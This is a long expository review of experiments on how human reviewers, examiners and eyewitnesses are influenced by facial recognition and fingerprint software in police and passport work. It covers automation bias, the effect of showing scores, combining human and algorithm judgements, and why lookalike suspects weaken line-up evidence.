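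People did worse with wrong labels than with right ones in every row, even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. In that first experiment, the difference between right and wrong labels was reliable, but neither differed reliably from "unresolved". The most worrying result for police work is in the second row, where students who saw two different people with the label "same" accepted them as one person 48 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they were given no answer.

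Fysh and Bindemann suggested that some students may have attended to the labels instead of the faces, which would reduce sensitivity. Howard and colleagues tested this and found no such loss. Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different", and the margins of error overlapped. But the criterion moved, from 0.05 with "same" to 0.27 with "different". In the middle of the seven-point answer scale, this shift was enough to change an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

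The students' averages fit the same explanation. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.99 with "same" labels and 0.94 with "different" ones, while the criterion moves from −0.54 to 0.06. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages rather than each student's answers.

Barragan and colleagues found that the masks reduced sensitivity by hiding part of the face, while the labels shifted the criterion by 0.21 without masks and by 0.45 with them. People therefore relied on the label more when they could see less of the face. A reviewer with a dark or partly hidden probe image also has less of the face to judge by.

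In Howard and colleagues' study, labels from people and from computers shifted volunteers' answers equally. Yet before the test, 18 percent of the volunteers asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, while 8 percent of those asked about computers distrusted computers. It is therefore doubtful that the effect depends on special faith in machines. A reviewer might be swayed just as much by hearing a colleague's opinion first.

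### When leaning on the label is reasonable

Moving the criterion can be reasonable, because people should need less visual evidence to agree with a label that is usually right. The labels in the Maryland studies carried no information, but the volunteers in the first study could not have known that.

Barragan and colleagues also tested what happens when people are told how accurate the algorithm is. Of the 497 people in this second study, 163 formed a control group that judged unmasked faces without labels. The researchers told the other 334, who judged masked faces with labels, that the algorithm was right either 65 or 95 percent of the time, but it was still right only half the time. The labels shifted the criterion by 0.16 for people told 65 percent and by 0.25 for those told 95 percent. Both shifts were smaller than the 0.45 in the earlier masked group, which was given no figure, but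 only the shift in the 65 percent group was reliably smaller. The researchers suggest that people had assumed the algorithm was highly accurate until they were reminded that it made errors.

But people who fully believed the 95 percent figure should have followed the label on almost every pair, and participants followed it far less often than that. A warning about errors can make people more independent of the software without making their reliance match its real accuracy.

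Even when it is reasonable for a reviewer to lean on the software's answer, doing so creates a problem for the next person who uses the review. A detective who hears that the software and a reviewer both found a match may treat these as two separate pieces of evidence. Among Howard and colleagues' volunteers, a "same" answer without a label was 3.7 times as likely for a same-person pair as for a different-person pair (0.70 ÷ 0.19). With a "same" label, it was only 2.9 times as likely (0.72 ÷ 0.25). In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.6. The reviewer's agreement still adds something to the software's verdict, but less than if the reviewer had judged the faces without seeing that verdict.

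### Better than alone, worse than the machine

Researchers can't measure how much a good aid helps by using labels that are wrong half the time. In 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock tested more accurate labels in five experiments. They used the answers of a real face recognition network, but reversed a few on pairs close to its threshold so that participants had errors to catch. Participants were more accurate with the aid than without it when it was right more than 90 percent of the time. In two of the experiments, 101 people went from 75.8 percent correct without help to 85.0 percent with an aid that was 97.6 percent correct (82 of 84 pairs).

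That is a large benefit from a line of text on a screen, but the participants would have scored much higher by copying every verdict.

The pattern held in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one* (2024), where Carragher, Sturman and Hancock studied 160 Americans recruited online. Each person judged forty pairs alone and another forty with an aid. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the aid was right 95 percent of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2 percent alone to 91.3 percent with the aid.

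The aid made two errors in forty pairs. The published averages imply that the average person corrected about 1.1 of them and accepted the other 0.9, but also overrode about 2.6 correct verdicts. Over-reliance therefore caused about a quarter of the final errors, and wrongful overriding caused the rest. For a person whom the software has wrongly matched, the accepted errors matter far more than the wrongful overrides, even though the total alone would suggest that people should trust the aid more.

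Trust had opposite effects on these two kinds of error. The 130 participants who said beforehand that they trusted the aid typically improved by 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who did not. But the participants who trusted the aid were worse at catching its mistakes. Without a verdict, both groups were right on about 78 percent of the pairs that the researchers had chosen as the aid's errors. With the wrong verdict on the screen, accuracy was 53 percent for those who trusted the aid and 67 percent for those who didn't. Each person saw only two such pairs, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

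Some people combined their own judgement with the aid successfully. Fifteen of the 160 got every aided pair right, so they corrected both of the aid's errors and overrode none of its correct verdicts. With only two errors to catch, luck may explain some of these perfect scores. Another 37 people scored 95 percent, the same as the aid, but only eight of them accepted every verdict. Eight others corrected both errors but overrode two correct verdicts.

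Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of an aid that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then gave a final answer. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. The aid helped most when time was shortest, with accuracy rising from about 63 to 78 percent at two seconds and from about 68 to 80 percent at ten. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, had shown a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

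Participants were also only slightly more willing to change their minds when the machine was right than when it was wrong. When a correct verdict contradicted their first answer, they changed it about half the time. When a wrong verdict contradicted a correct first answer, accuracy fell by 31 to 45 percent of its starting level, depending on the viewing time. Accuracy did not fall reliably further under time pressure, but with only two wrong verdicts in each time condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

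Both papers report that aid increased sensitivity as well as accuracy, and neither analyses shifts in the criterion. The increase doesn't mean that people saw the faces better, because an aided answer includes information from the machine. A person who copied a good aid without looking at the faces would also score as highly sensitive. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem because their labels carried no information.

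People helped by a machine sometimes do better than the machine. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the "same" and "different" labels were right 75 percent of the time, and students working alone were right on about 74 percent of pairs. When students saw one of these labels, they were right about 79 percent of the time. But the machine in that experiment was hardly better than the students, and the researchers had not put its errors on especially difficult pairs. Carragher and Hancock found that people and a real network tend to struggle with the same pairs, which leaves people fewer chances to correct the software.

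### A bare verdict or a score

When software reports only "match", a reviewer can't tell whether the similarity score was high or barely passed the threshold. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing the score helps. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces. Only 10 percent of the pairs were of different people, to reflect the fact that most travellers carry their own passports. One group of 54 people saw the software's score, from 0 to 1, with an explanation that 0.5 was the threshold. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Everyone judged each pair before and after seeing the machine's answer.

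The researchers used real software, left its answers unchanged and told participants that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. It was right on all 160 pairs, so participants could have scored perfectly by copying its answers, but none did.

The score and the bare verdict increased sensitivity by almost the same amount, but the criterion differed. People who saw only the verdict were more willing to say "same", so they judged more different-person pairs to be the same person. They showed this bias even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict on a pair, and it was already apparent in the first forty pairs. A likely reason is that they had seen "match" repeatedly and had come to expect it.

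Scores also helped people adjust their confidence. Those who saw a score became much more confident when it was far from the threshold and only slightly more confident when it was close. Those who saw only the verdict became more confident by about the same amount on every pair, including those closest to the threshold, where the verdict had the least support.

Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the score, and their findings support this with some qualifications. They tested another 111 people who saw no machine output, and these people were about as ready to say "same" as the verdict group had been in its unaided answers. The verdict may therefore not have caused the leaning toward "same". Most pairs showed one person, which could cause that leaning without any machine, and seeing the scores may have reduced it. Because the software made no errors, the experiment can't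 show whether a score helps people catch them. Carragher and Hancock had earlier displayed a score beside the verdict of an aid that did make errors, and found no improvement over the verdict alone. Their participants, however, could answer only "same" or "different".

The participants also had more help in reading the score than many reviewers do, because Mueller and colleagues rescaled it to put the threshold at the midpoint of the scale and explained it in advance. The participants' experience with single pairs would make them too confident about the same score in a search of a large gallery.

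### How well people judged themselves

People judged their own accuracy poorly. In the trust study, participants matched their first forty pairs without help and then estimated that they had got 64 percent right on average, when they had actually got 82 percent right. Those who gave higher estimates had done only slightly better than those who gave lower ones, and general confidence in matching faces was unrelated to performance. Mueller and colleagues found a somewhat stronger but still weak correlation of 0.34 between estimated and actual unaided accuracy.

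Many participants in the trust study seem to have expected to do worse with the aid than it would have done alone. They knew that it was right 95 percent of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5 percent with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the aid. The researchers couldn't tell whether participants intended to override correct verdicts or had ignored the accuracy figure.

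Confidence in a particular answer was more informative. In the time-pressure experiment, people's first answers were right 57 percent of the time when they said they were guessing and 74 percent when they said "definitely". After they saw the machine's verdict, the share of "definitely" answers rose from 34 to 44 percent, and 87 percent of those answers were right. Part of that certainty came from the machine, so when a detective asks a reviewer how sure they are, the reply may partly repeat the software's verdict.

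Confidence can also stay the same when the task gets harder. In Barragan and colleagues' first study, masks reduced accuracy from about 80 to 66 percent, but average confidence was 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 3 with or without them. In their larger study, however, people who judged masked faces after reading an accuracy figure were slightly less confident.

### Lay people, single pairs and frequent errors

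The participants were students, paid volunteers and people recruited online, who may differ from the trained staff who took part in other experiments. Their mistakes affected no one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who know the consequences of missing a false passport might be less inclined to answer "match". That is plausible for border officers, but police reviewers may feel a different pressure, because rejecting every candidate leaves the detective without a name.

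Experiments with single pairs also leave out part of what a police reviewer sees. The reviewer in Cole's case saw fifty faces ranked by similarity, none of them labeled as the thief. A high rank is a vaguer hint than the word "same", and a list lets the reviewer compare candidates with one another. The size of the label effect in these experiments therefore doesn't show how strongly a rank influences a reviewer.

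The aids' errors were also unrealistic. The aids were wrong on between none and half of the pairs, while the best current systems are more than 99.9 percent accurate in one-to-one tests with good photographs. Barragan and colleagues add that modern commercial software would not have misjudged any of their pairs. When such software reports a false match, the two people probably look very much alike, so reviewers may catch fewer real errors than these participants did. But Carragher and Hancock found, to their surprise, that aided accuracy was the same whether they placed the aid's errors on pairs that people found easy or on pairs that people found hard.

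Rare errors may also be harder to notice because people stop expecting them. Fysh and Bindemann examined this in their third experiment, where wrong labels appeared only among the last 70 pairs, after 140 pairs without any. For the first 70 pairs, students learned after each answer whether they had been right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. Students caught reliably fewer wrong labels than those in the first experiment, who had tried to ignore the labels, but not reliably fewer than those in the second. The 39-point gap is also uncertain, because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong "same" label. Reviewers who use accurate software may see far more than 140 pairs before they encounter an error.

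## Experiments on catching false matches

The label experiments did not show how often reviewers catch the false matches that working software makes. Agencies rely on reviewers to notice these errors, which usually involve two people who look very alike.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues collected false matches made by four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They used good passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and ran nearly nine million comparisons in all. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. These thresholds divide the false matches into three ranges. Pairs in the loosest range pass the 1-in-1,000 threshold but not the 1-in-10,000 threshold, while pairs in the strictest range still pass at 1 in 100,000.

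The researchers left out twins and took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each range for each algorithm. The 801 reviewers, who had no training in comparing faces, each judged twelve pairs from one algorithm on a tablet. Nine of the pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. Reviewers had no time limit. The researchers counted "not sure" answers as "different".

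The screen showed no verdict or score, so reviewers had an easier job than people who see a wrong label. Fysh and Bindemann found that overruling a wrong label is harder than judging the same faces unaided.

Reviewers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the loosest range, about 10 percent in the middle range and 21 percent in the strictest. Misses more than doubled from the loosest range to the strictest, while detection fell from about 91 to 79 percent. These results don't support the statement by Edakoth and colleagues, in their discussion, that detection "dropped by more than half" at the highest threshold.

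Sensitivity fell from 1.81 in the loosest range to 1.24 in the strictest, and the criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.18. The simplest explanation is that the strangers in the strictest range looked more alike. The figures for every range use the same three same-person pairs, so a rise in wrong acceptances automatically lowers both numbers. The lower criterion doesn't show that reviewers became readier to say "same", because pairs from all three ranges came in random order and reviewers couldn't tell which range a pair came from.

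They were also harder to tell apart than faces that people had selected for difficulty. For a standard face-matching test, software found similar faces, and experts and novices then helped choose among them. Sensitivity on short versions of that test is between 1.64 and 1.75.

Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. Every true match had a higher similarity score than any false match, so a strict enough threshold would have sorted all twelve pairs correctly.

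The four algorithms differed in how convincing their errors were. Reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the strictest false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 percent from a third and 29 percent from the fourth, as calculated from the published sensitivities and criteria. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when they choose software. The suggestion is reasonable, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the figures are precise for those pairs, but one pair of unusually similar faces could account for much of the difference between two algorithms.

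### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A stricter threshold leaves reviewers with harder errors, but also with far fewer of them. In a million comparisons between different people, about 1,000 pairs pass the loosest threshold and 100 pass the next, so 900 fall in the range between them:

| Range of false match rates | False matches per million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
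|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 9 | 21% | 2 |

A system set to one in 1,000 reports the false matches in all three rows, and reviewers miss about 88 of them. At one in 100,000, it reports only those in the last row, and reviewers miss about two. (Each setting also reports one more false match per million comparisons that scores above everything in the table, and the experiment didn't test those.) An agency that wants fewer wrongly identified people should still choose the stricter setting, but it should not expect its reviewers to remove the same proportion of errors as at the looser one.

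The numbers left after review are probably too high for photographs of this quality, because the researchers tested the hardest pairs in each range. By a rough calculation, there were about 2,000 pairs per algorithm in the loosest range and 20 in the strictest. Taking the hardest three from 2,000 is a more extreme selection than taking the hardest three from 20, so the 77 is likely to be more of an overestimate than the 2.

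Other features of the experiment made the task easier than police work. The photographs were all sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". A collection of about 2,100 people contains few very close lookalikes.

The last limitation matters most for searches of large galleries. In a gallery of two million strangers, the fourth most similar face is among the roughly one in 500,000 that most resemble the probe. If the frame from the shop had been as good as these photographs, Cole would have fallen in the strictest range, and the top candidate would have been beyond it. Edakoth and colleagues had too few faces to test such pairs, but they expect reviewers to do worse on them.

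The experiment also shows how much a reviewer's approval should raise an investigator's confidence. In the invented search of a million people, with a false match rate of one in 100,000, the software returned ten innocent people and 0.45 culprits on average. A reviewer who did as well as these volunteers did on the strictest pairs would pass on 2.1 innocent people and 0.3 culprits. The culprit's share of the faces that reach the detective would rise from 4 percent to about 13 percent, so a match that passed review would still probably be wrong.

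### Passport officers and candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people whose job is to review candidate lists. The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study never saw such a list.

The Australian Passport Office searches its database for each new applicant's face to find people who already hold a passport in another name. White and colleagues recreated the task with real passport photographs. Commercial software searched more than a million pictures and returned the eight strangers it rated most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. They arranged the faces in random order, so position did not indicate which face, if any, was the applicant's.

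The participants were 24 review staff who check such lists in their daily work, seven specialist examiners who analyse suspicious cases in detail, and 48 untrained students and members of the public. Everyone saw 180 lists for up to 18 seconds each. The review staff were right on 48.1 percent of lists and the untrained group on 47.6 percent. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50 percent but would have found no frauds.

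The examiners were right on 69.1 percent. They missed an applicant who was in the list about as often as the others did, but they were much less likely to pick out a stranger instead. They also did better than the others on lists without the applicant. Police need this skill to avoid accusing innocent people, but the study tested only seven examiners, too few to measure it precisely.

The task was difficult partly because the older photographs of adult applicants were almost ten years old on average. But an age gap can't explain why people did so badly when the applicant wasn't in the list. White and colleagues attribute this to the size of the database. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen the strangers for each ten-photograph list from a small collection, and errors were around 30 percent.

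The composition of the database may matter too. Participants were right slightly more often when the applicant was not white (52.3 percent, against 48.1 percent for white applicants), although earlier studies usually found that people make more errors with faces of another ethnicity than their own. White and colleagues suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. They didn't set out to test this explanation, but it fits the evidence that searches become harder as a gallery holds more people from the same group.

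A real passport officer hardly ever finds the applicant in the list, because fraud is rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400, and expect people to miss more matches when matches are this rare. For police, the more important error is picking a stranger when the culprit is absent. Reviewers who rarely see a true match might make this error less often, because they become more inclined to reject every candidate.

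### How rank affects fingerprint examiners

White and colleagues hid the software's ranking, but reviewers normally see it. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether rank influences professional fingerprint examiners. They put their test lists into the ordinary work of 23 examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. This is a considerable strength, because people may take more care when they know they are being watched, and may not be swayed by details of a case they know is invented.

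The researchers chose 160 marks of medium or low quality and used software to produce a list of ten or twenty candidates for each. They put the correct print at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom of the list, or left it out. For the same mark, its position varied between examiners. Each examiner had to judge every candidate in every list, a total of 55,200 comparisons across the group.

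The matching print's position in the list did not reliably change how often examiners failed to identify it. They missed it 26 percent of the time when it was at the top, 28 percent near the top, 31 percent low down and 26 percent at the bottom, and differences of this size could be due to chance. But they spent longer on the same print when it was at the top. Quick decisions were more often wrong, and this link was stronger when the matching print was further down. Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank affects how carefully examiners look and, as a result, sometimes what they decide.

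Wrong identifications were rare, with 49 in 3,680 lists. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had marked more than one print in the same list as a match. Only one could be right, so the examiner had probably pressed a wrong button at least once. The errors clustered in the first two places on the list, whether or not these 37 are counted.

This clustering could arise because examiners trust the software's ranking or because the software ranks the most confusing prints first. Dror and Wertheim reject the second explanation because examiners sometimes accepted a wrong print near the top when the right one was lower in the same list. This evidence isn't decisive, because an examiner can find the wrong print more convincing regardless of its rank, especially when the mark is poor. An examiner who has already made an identification may also pay less attention to the remaining candidates, whether or not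 he trusts the software. Once the researchers set aside the probable button errors, the lists of twenty contained no cases in which an examiner accepted a wrong print ranked above the right one.

Their second experiment shuffled some lists to separate rank from resemblance. The 31 wrong identifications again tended to occur near the top, and examiners missed more correct prints in the shuffled lists. But the analysis of position pooled shuffled and unshuffled lists, so it can't fully separate the effects of rank and resemblance. In a third experiment, the position of the correct print had no overall effect on how often examiners missed it or how long they spent on it. There is fairly good but inconsistent evidence that examiners look harder at the top of a list, and weak evidence that rank alone causes false identifications.

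Examiners also have a reason to look harder at the top of the list, because most correct results come first. Shuffling the list removes both a possible source of bias and a useful clue. The fingerprint paper *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police force that is considering shuffled lists without scores, and calls for more research on the effects.

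Even so, the fingerprint examiners accepted far fewer wrong candidates than the people who reviewed faces, perhaps partly because of their profession. But the software searched only about 3,000 people's prints, and Dror and Wertheim warn that such a small collection may have produced few close lookalikes. The examiners' error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often they would err with candidates from a national database.

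### Experience, training and natural ability

Passport staff's accuracy in the candidate-list test was unrelated to their years of employment, even though they checked about 60 candidate lists a day on average and some had worked in the passport office for decades. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, an earlier study by White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and neither experience nor training made a difference.

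One likely reason is that they rarely learn whether they were right. An officer who wrongly clears a fraudulent application usually never hears of it. White and colleagues point to other studies in which people matched faces better after feedback, and suggest that the examiners may have learned from working and discussing cases with other specialists. But the examiners may also have been good at the task before they started. The passport office had no formal selection test, but people who are good at comparing faces may choose to specialize in it.

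Larger tests confirm that some professionals are much better than novices. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips of NIST and others published a comparison using twenty difficult pairs of faces. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports error rates of more than 30 percent for students and less than 10 percent for the professional face-comparison groups. Nine of the 87 professionals got the maximum score. According to the study's summary in Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine*, fingerprint examiners were less accurate than the face specialists, so skill with prints does not simply carry over to faces. The same summary notes that the best algorithm, from 2017, scored above the typical face examiner.

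*A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) found that the professional advantage extends to pairs in which one face is masked. The 61 examiners and the 39 professional teams both did better than the comparison groups.

These comparisons don't show that a course would turn an ordinary reviewer into an examiner. In 2021, White, Towler and colleagues told a British parliamentary inquiry that commercial courses are often ineffective, even when trainees rate them highly (*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*). They wrote that some training methods help in the laboratory, but that the gains are much smaller than those from choosing people with high natural ability. Telling novices which facial features to compare is one method that has helped.

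Selection also has the advantage that a police force can begin by testing its reviewers. Years of service are a very poor guide to a reviewer's accuracy. A force that has measured accuracy can give difficult lists to its best reviewers and tell a detective how much weight a particular reviewer's opinion deserves.

### When two judgements are better than one

A reviewer who sees the software's answer before accepting or overruling it often does worse than the software alone. An alternative is to collect the two judgements separately and average them. UNSW Sydney (2018), describing the comparison by Phillips and others, reported that combinations of human and computer judgements were the most accurate. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when combining them helps.

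The researchers used existing answers from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. Without seeing anyone else's answers, these people had rated 84 pairs of faces from "sure they are the same person" to "sure they are different people". An algorithm had scored the same pairs. The researchers rescaled its scores to match the human ratings and averaged them with each person's ratings.

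Averaging takes into account the confidence of both the software and the reviewer. If the software slightly favors "same" and the reviewer is certain that the faces are different, the average is "different". This works well when the reviewer's certainty is usually justified, but a poor reviewer's confident mistakes outweigh the software's correct, low-confidence answers.

In a simple model, averaging a person's impression of likeness with a machine's improves on the better of the two only if the weaker one has more than about 41 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity. The model assumes that both impressions have the same amount of random error and that the errors are unrelated. If the sensitivities are d₁ and d₂, the sensitivity of the average is (d₁ + d₂) ÷ √2. Two sensitivities of 2 therefore combine to give 2.83. Combining 2 with 1 gives only 2.12, and combining 2 with 0.5 gives 1.77,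 which is worse than the stronger one alone.

Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern. They measured accuracy as the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algorithm scored 0.947. Adding a person's judgments improved on that if the person scored no more than about 0.092 lower, but most people who scored below that made the result worse. When the researchers combined each person's judgments with the algorithm's, average accuracy was 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. When they added only the judgments of people within that 0.092 margin and otherwise used the algorithm's answer, the average was 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947.

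The researchers repeated the analysis with 184 people and a better algorithm on the twenty pairs from the 2018 comparison. The pattern held, but the limit was twice as wide, at 0.188. When the limits are converted to sensitivities, the weakest useful partner had about 65 percent of the algorithm's sensitivity in the first test and 43 percent in the second. The first figure is well above the 41 percent in the simple model, as one would expect if people and software make some of the same mistakes. An agency can't copy either limit, because each depends on the faces, the people and the software. The researchers also set each limit using the same answers they then used to measure the benefit, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would with new people.

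Two people can help each other in the same way. On the first test, the best possible pairs of human judges did about as well as the selective combination with the algorithm, but on the second they did worse. Random pairs did much worse than well-chosen ones. A police force that adds a second reviewer without knowing how good either reviewer is may gain much less than it expects.

The algorithms in the two tests date from 2015 and 2017. Current software is so accurate on good photographs that fewer people will be accurate enough to improve its results. The test pairs were also a mixture of faces rather than only the algorithm's own false matches, so the results don't show how many of those errors averaging would catch.

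In a police search, the software also chooses which faces the reviewer sees. The top scores on Cole's list were so close that they are little help in telling which candidate, if any, is the thief. The software may be far better than a person at finding fifty similar faces among two million but hardly better at choosing between them. If so, a capable reviewer who rated the fifty without seeing their ranks or scores could add more than the software's overall accuracy suggests.

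## How a match affects witnesses and later examiners

After a reviewer accepts Cole as the man in the image, other people begin to produce evidence about him, and some of it may seem to confirm the match even if the match is false. The search picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit well may choose the same innocent man. Examiners and detectives who have heard about the match may also interpret unclear evidence as pointing to him. Police can guard against that by not telling them about the match, but secrecy doesn't stop a resemblance from misleading a witness such as the shop assistant, who chose Cole's photograph without knowing about the search.

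### Why a witness may choose the lookalike

A photo line-up in the United States usually shows the suspect with five fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses among six equally plausible faces will choose a filler five times out of six. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing mistaken choices away from him, and that a suspect who stands out loses this protection.

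The same paper defines a fair line-up as one in which only a memory of the culprit could help someone tell the suspect from the fillers. Cole's line-up might pass that test, because someone who never saw the thief would see six similar men. But the shop assistant did see the thief, and the software ranked Cole near the top of two million people for resemblance to the thief. The officers chose the fillers without such a search. If they looked for men who resembled Cole, the fillers resemble the thief only because they resemble Cole.

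*Too good to be true* (2016), a paper on how unanimous evidence can mislead, describes one way an identity parade can become biased. An innocent suspect may happen to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, and witnesses will then choose him more often than chance predicts. When a face search has produced the suspect, this resemblance is not accidental, because the search selects people who look like the culprit.

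### What the witness's choice is worth

The invented search, with a false match rate of one in a million, gave odds of 0.45 to 1 that a returned person was the culprit, or a probability of 31 percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that witnesses choose a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 5 percent of the time, and an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time.

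| | If innocent suspects are ordinary | If innocent suspects are lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as likely a choice is when the suspect is guilty | 12 (60 ÷ 5) | 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) |
| Probability of guilt after a witness chooses him | 84% | 40% |
| Probability of guilt after two witnesses choose him | 98% | 50% |
| Probability of guilt after one witness does not choose him | 16% | 23% |

A detective who gives the witness's choice the same weight as in any other case will be 84 percent sure that a suspect is guilty when he is probably innocent. The detective is treating the choice as independent of the match, which would be correct only if witnesses chose matched innocent suspects no more often than other innocent suspects. They choose them more often because, of all the innocent people in the gallery, a face search finds those a witness is most likely to choose.

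A second witness helps much less than the detective would expect, because the same resemblance can mislead both witnesses. Even the 50 percent in the table may be too high. It is correct only if the witnesses' choices are independent when the suspect is a lookalike. But some lookalikes are closer than others, and one whom the first witness picked is probably among the closest, so the second witness is more likely to pick him too.

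A witness who looks at the suspect and doesn't choose him also provides evidence, as the last row shows. In the lookalike column, this lowers the probability from 31 percent to 23 percent. If the detective counts every choice as confirmation but blames every failure to choose on poor memory, his confidence can only go up.

### An experiment with line-ups after a face search

Argueta and colleagues tested whether witnesses choose the innocent people whom a search finds. They describe their experiment as the first on how gallery size affects a later line-up. Each of 104 students saw six line-ups, one per culprit. Before each line-up, the student studied a photograph of the culprit and then separated four more pictures of him from four pictures of similar-looking men. After a minute's break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit.

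Five of the six photographs showed fillers. For these, the researchers used the photographs ranked 21st to 25th out of 5,000 for similarity to the culprit. The sixth photograph showed either the culprit or the innocent man whom the software rated most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs.

| Sixth photograph | Students chose it | Students chose a filler | Students chose nobody |
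|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest innocent man among 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest innocent man among 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest innocent man among 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the two smaller galleries, students chose the innocent match only slightly more often than an average filler, whom they chose in 6 or 7 percent of line-ups. With the largest gallery, they chose him in 20.2 percent of line-ups, more than twice as often as an average filler (8.5 percent).

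These rates can replace the invented ones. If the probability of guilt again starts at 31 percent, a choice raises it to 75 percent when innocent suspects come from the gallery of 500, but only to 55 percent when they come from the gallery of 24,000. This loss is smaller than in the invented example, but police galleries are much larger than either of these. Argueta and colleagues mention a search of 49 million photographs in Michigan.

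The measured increase is uncertain. It is based on 21 choices in 104 line-ups, and the researchers tested the largest gallery only in a second phase of the experiment, after replacing two of the six culprits. Students in those line-ups also chose fillers somewhat more often. That difference could be due to chance, or the culprits in the second phase may have been harder to remember.

The students also had a better look at the culprit than the shop assistant had at the thief, because they handled photographs of him for one to five minutes. Someone who saw a face for a few seconds might be easier to mislead with a lookalike, or might be less willing to choose anybody, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for real witnesses. The researchers also noticed that students relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected a photograph of the culprit because his hair had changed.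 Face recognition software is meant to give more weight to stable features, so it may return a man whom a witness would reject because of his hair.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, which would be serious because a confident witness is more convincing. Their evidence is weak. When students chose someone, their average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference between the largest and the smallest could easily be chance. The averages also include students who chose fillers, and with the largest gallery, twice as many students chose fillers as chose the lookalike.

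Older research on unfair line-ups is consistent with the main result. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* reports an experiment with 8,925 people, which compared line-ups in which a distinctive suspect stood out with line-ups made fair by three methods that police use. When the suspect stood out, people were more willing to choose him and worse at telling an innocent suspect from a guilty one. The experiment is indirect evidence about face searches, because anybody could see that its distinctive suspects differed from the fillers, while a lookalike found by a search stands out only to someone who remembers the culprit.

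### Suspicion that begins with a face

Ryan Fitzgerald, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, argues that the problem predates facial recognition software. In a March 2026 presentation, *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, he groups face searches with two other ways in which police come to suspect someone because of his appearance: a victim sees him in the street, or he looks like a composite sketch. In each case, an innocent suspect probably resembles the culprit, so an eyewitness identification of him is less reliable.

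Fitzgerald's example is Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent American whom a victim pointed out in the street. Four more victims then identified him in police line-ups. If the first victim chose him because he looked like her attacker, the others had the same reason to choose him, so the agreement of all five would be weaker evidence than it seems.

If software and an examiner wrongly match a crime-scene fingerprint to an innocent man, there is no reason, unlike with a face search, to expect him to look like the culprit. A witness who then picks him out of a line-up provides a new kind of evidence, and the 84 percent in the table would be about right. The detective in Cole's case should therefore look for evidence about something the face search did not compare.

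Fitzgerald cites draft guidance that police should not rely on eyewitness identification alone to corroborate a face recognition lead. The guidance comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes standards for face comparison. According to Argueta and colleagues, a 2026 Indiana law goes further and forbids a line-up after a face search unless police have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime.

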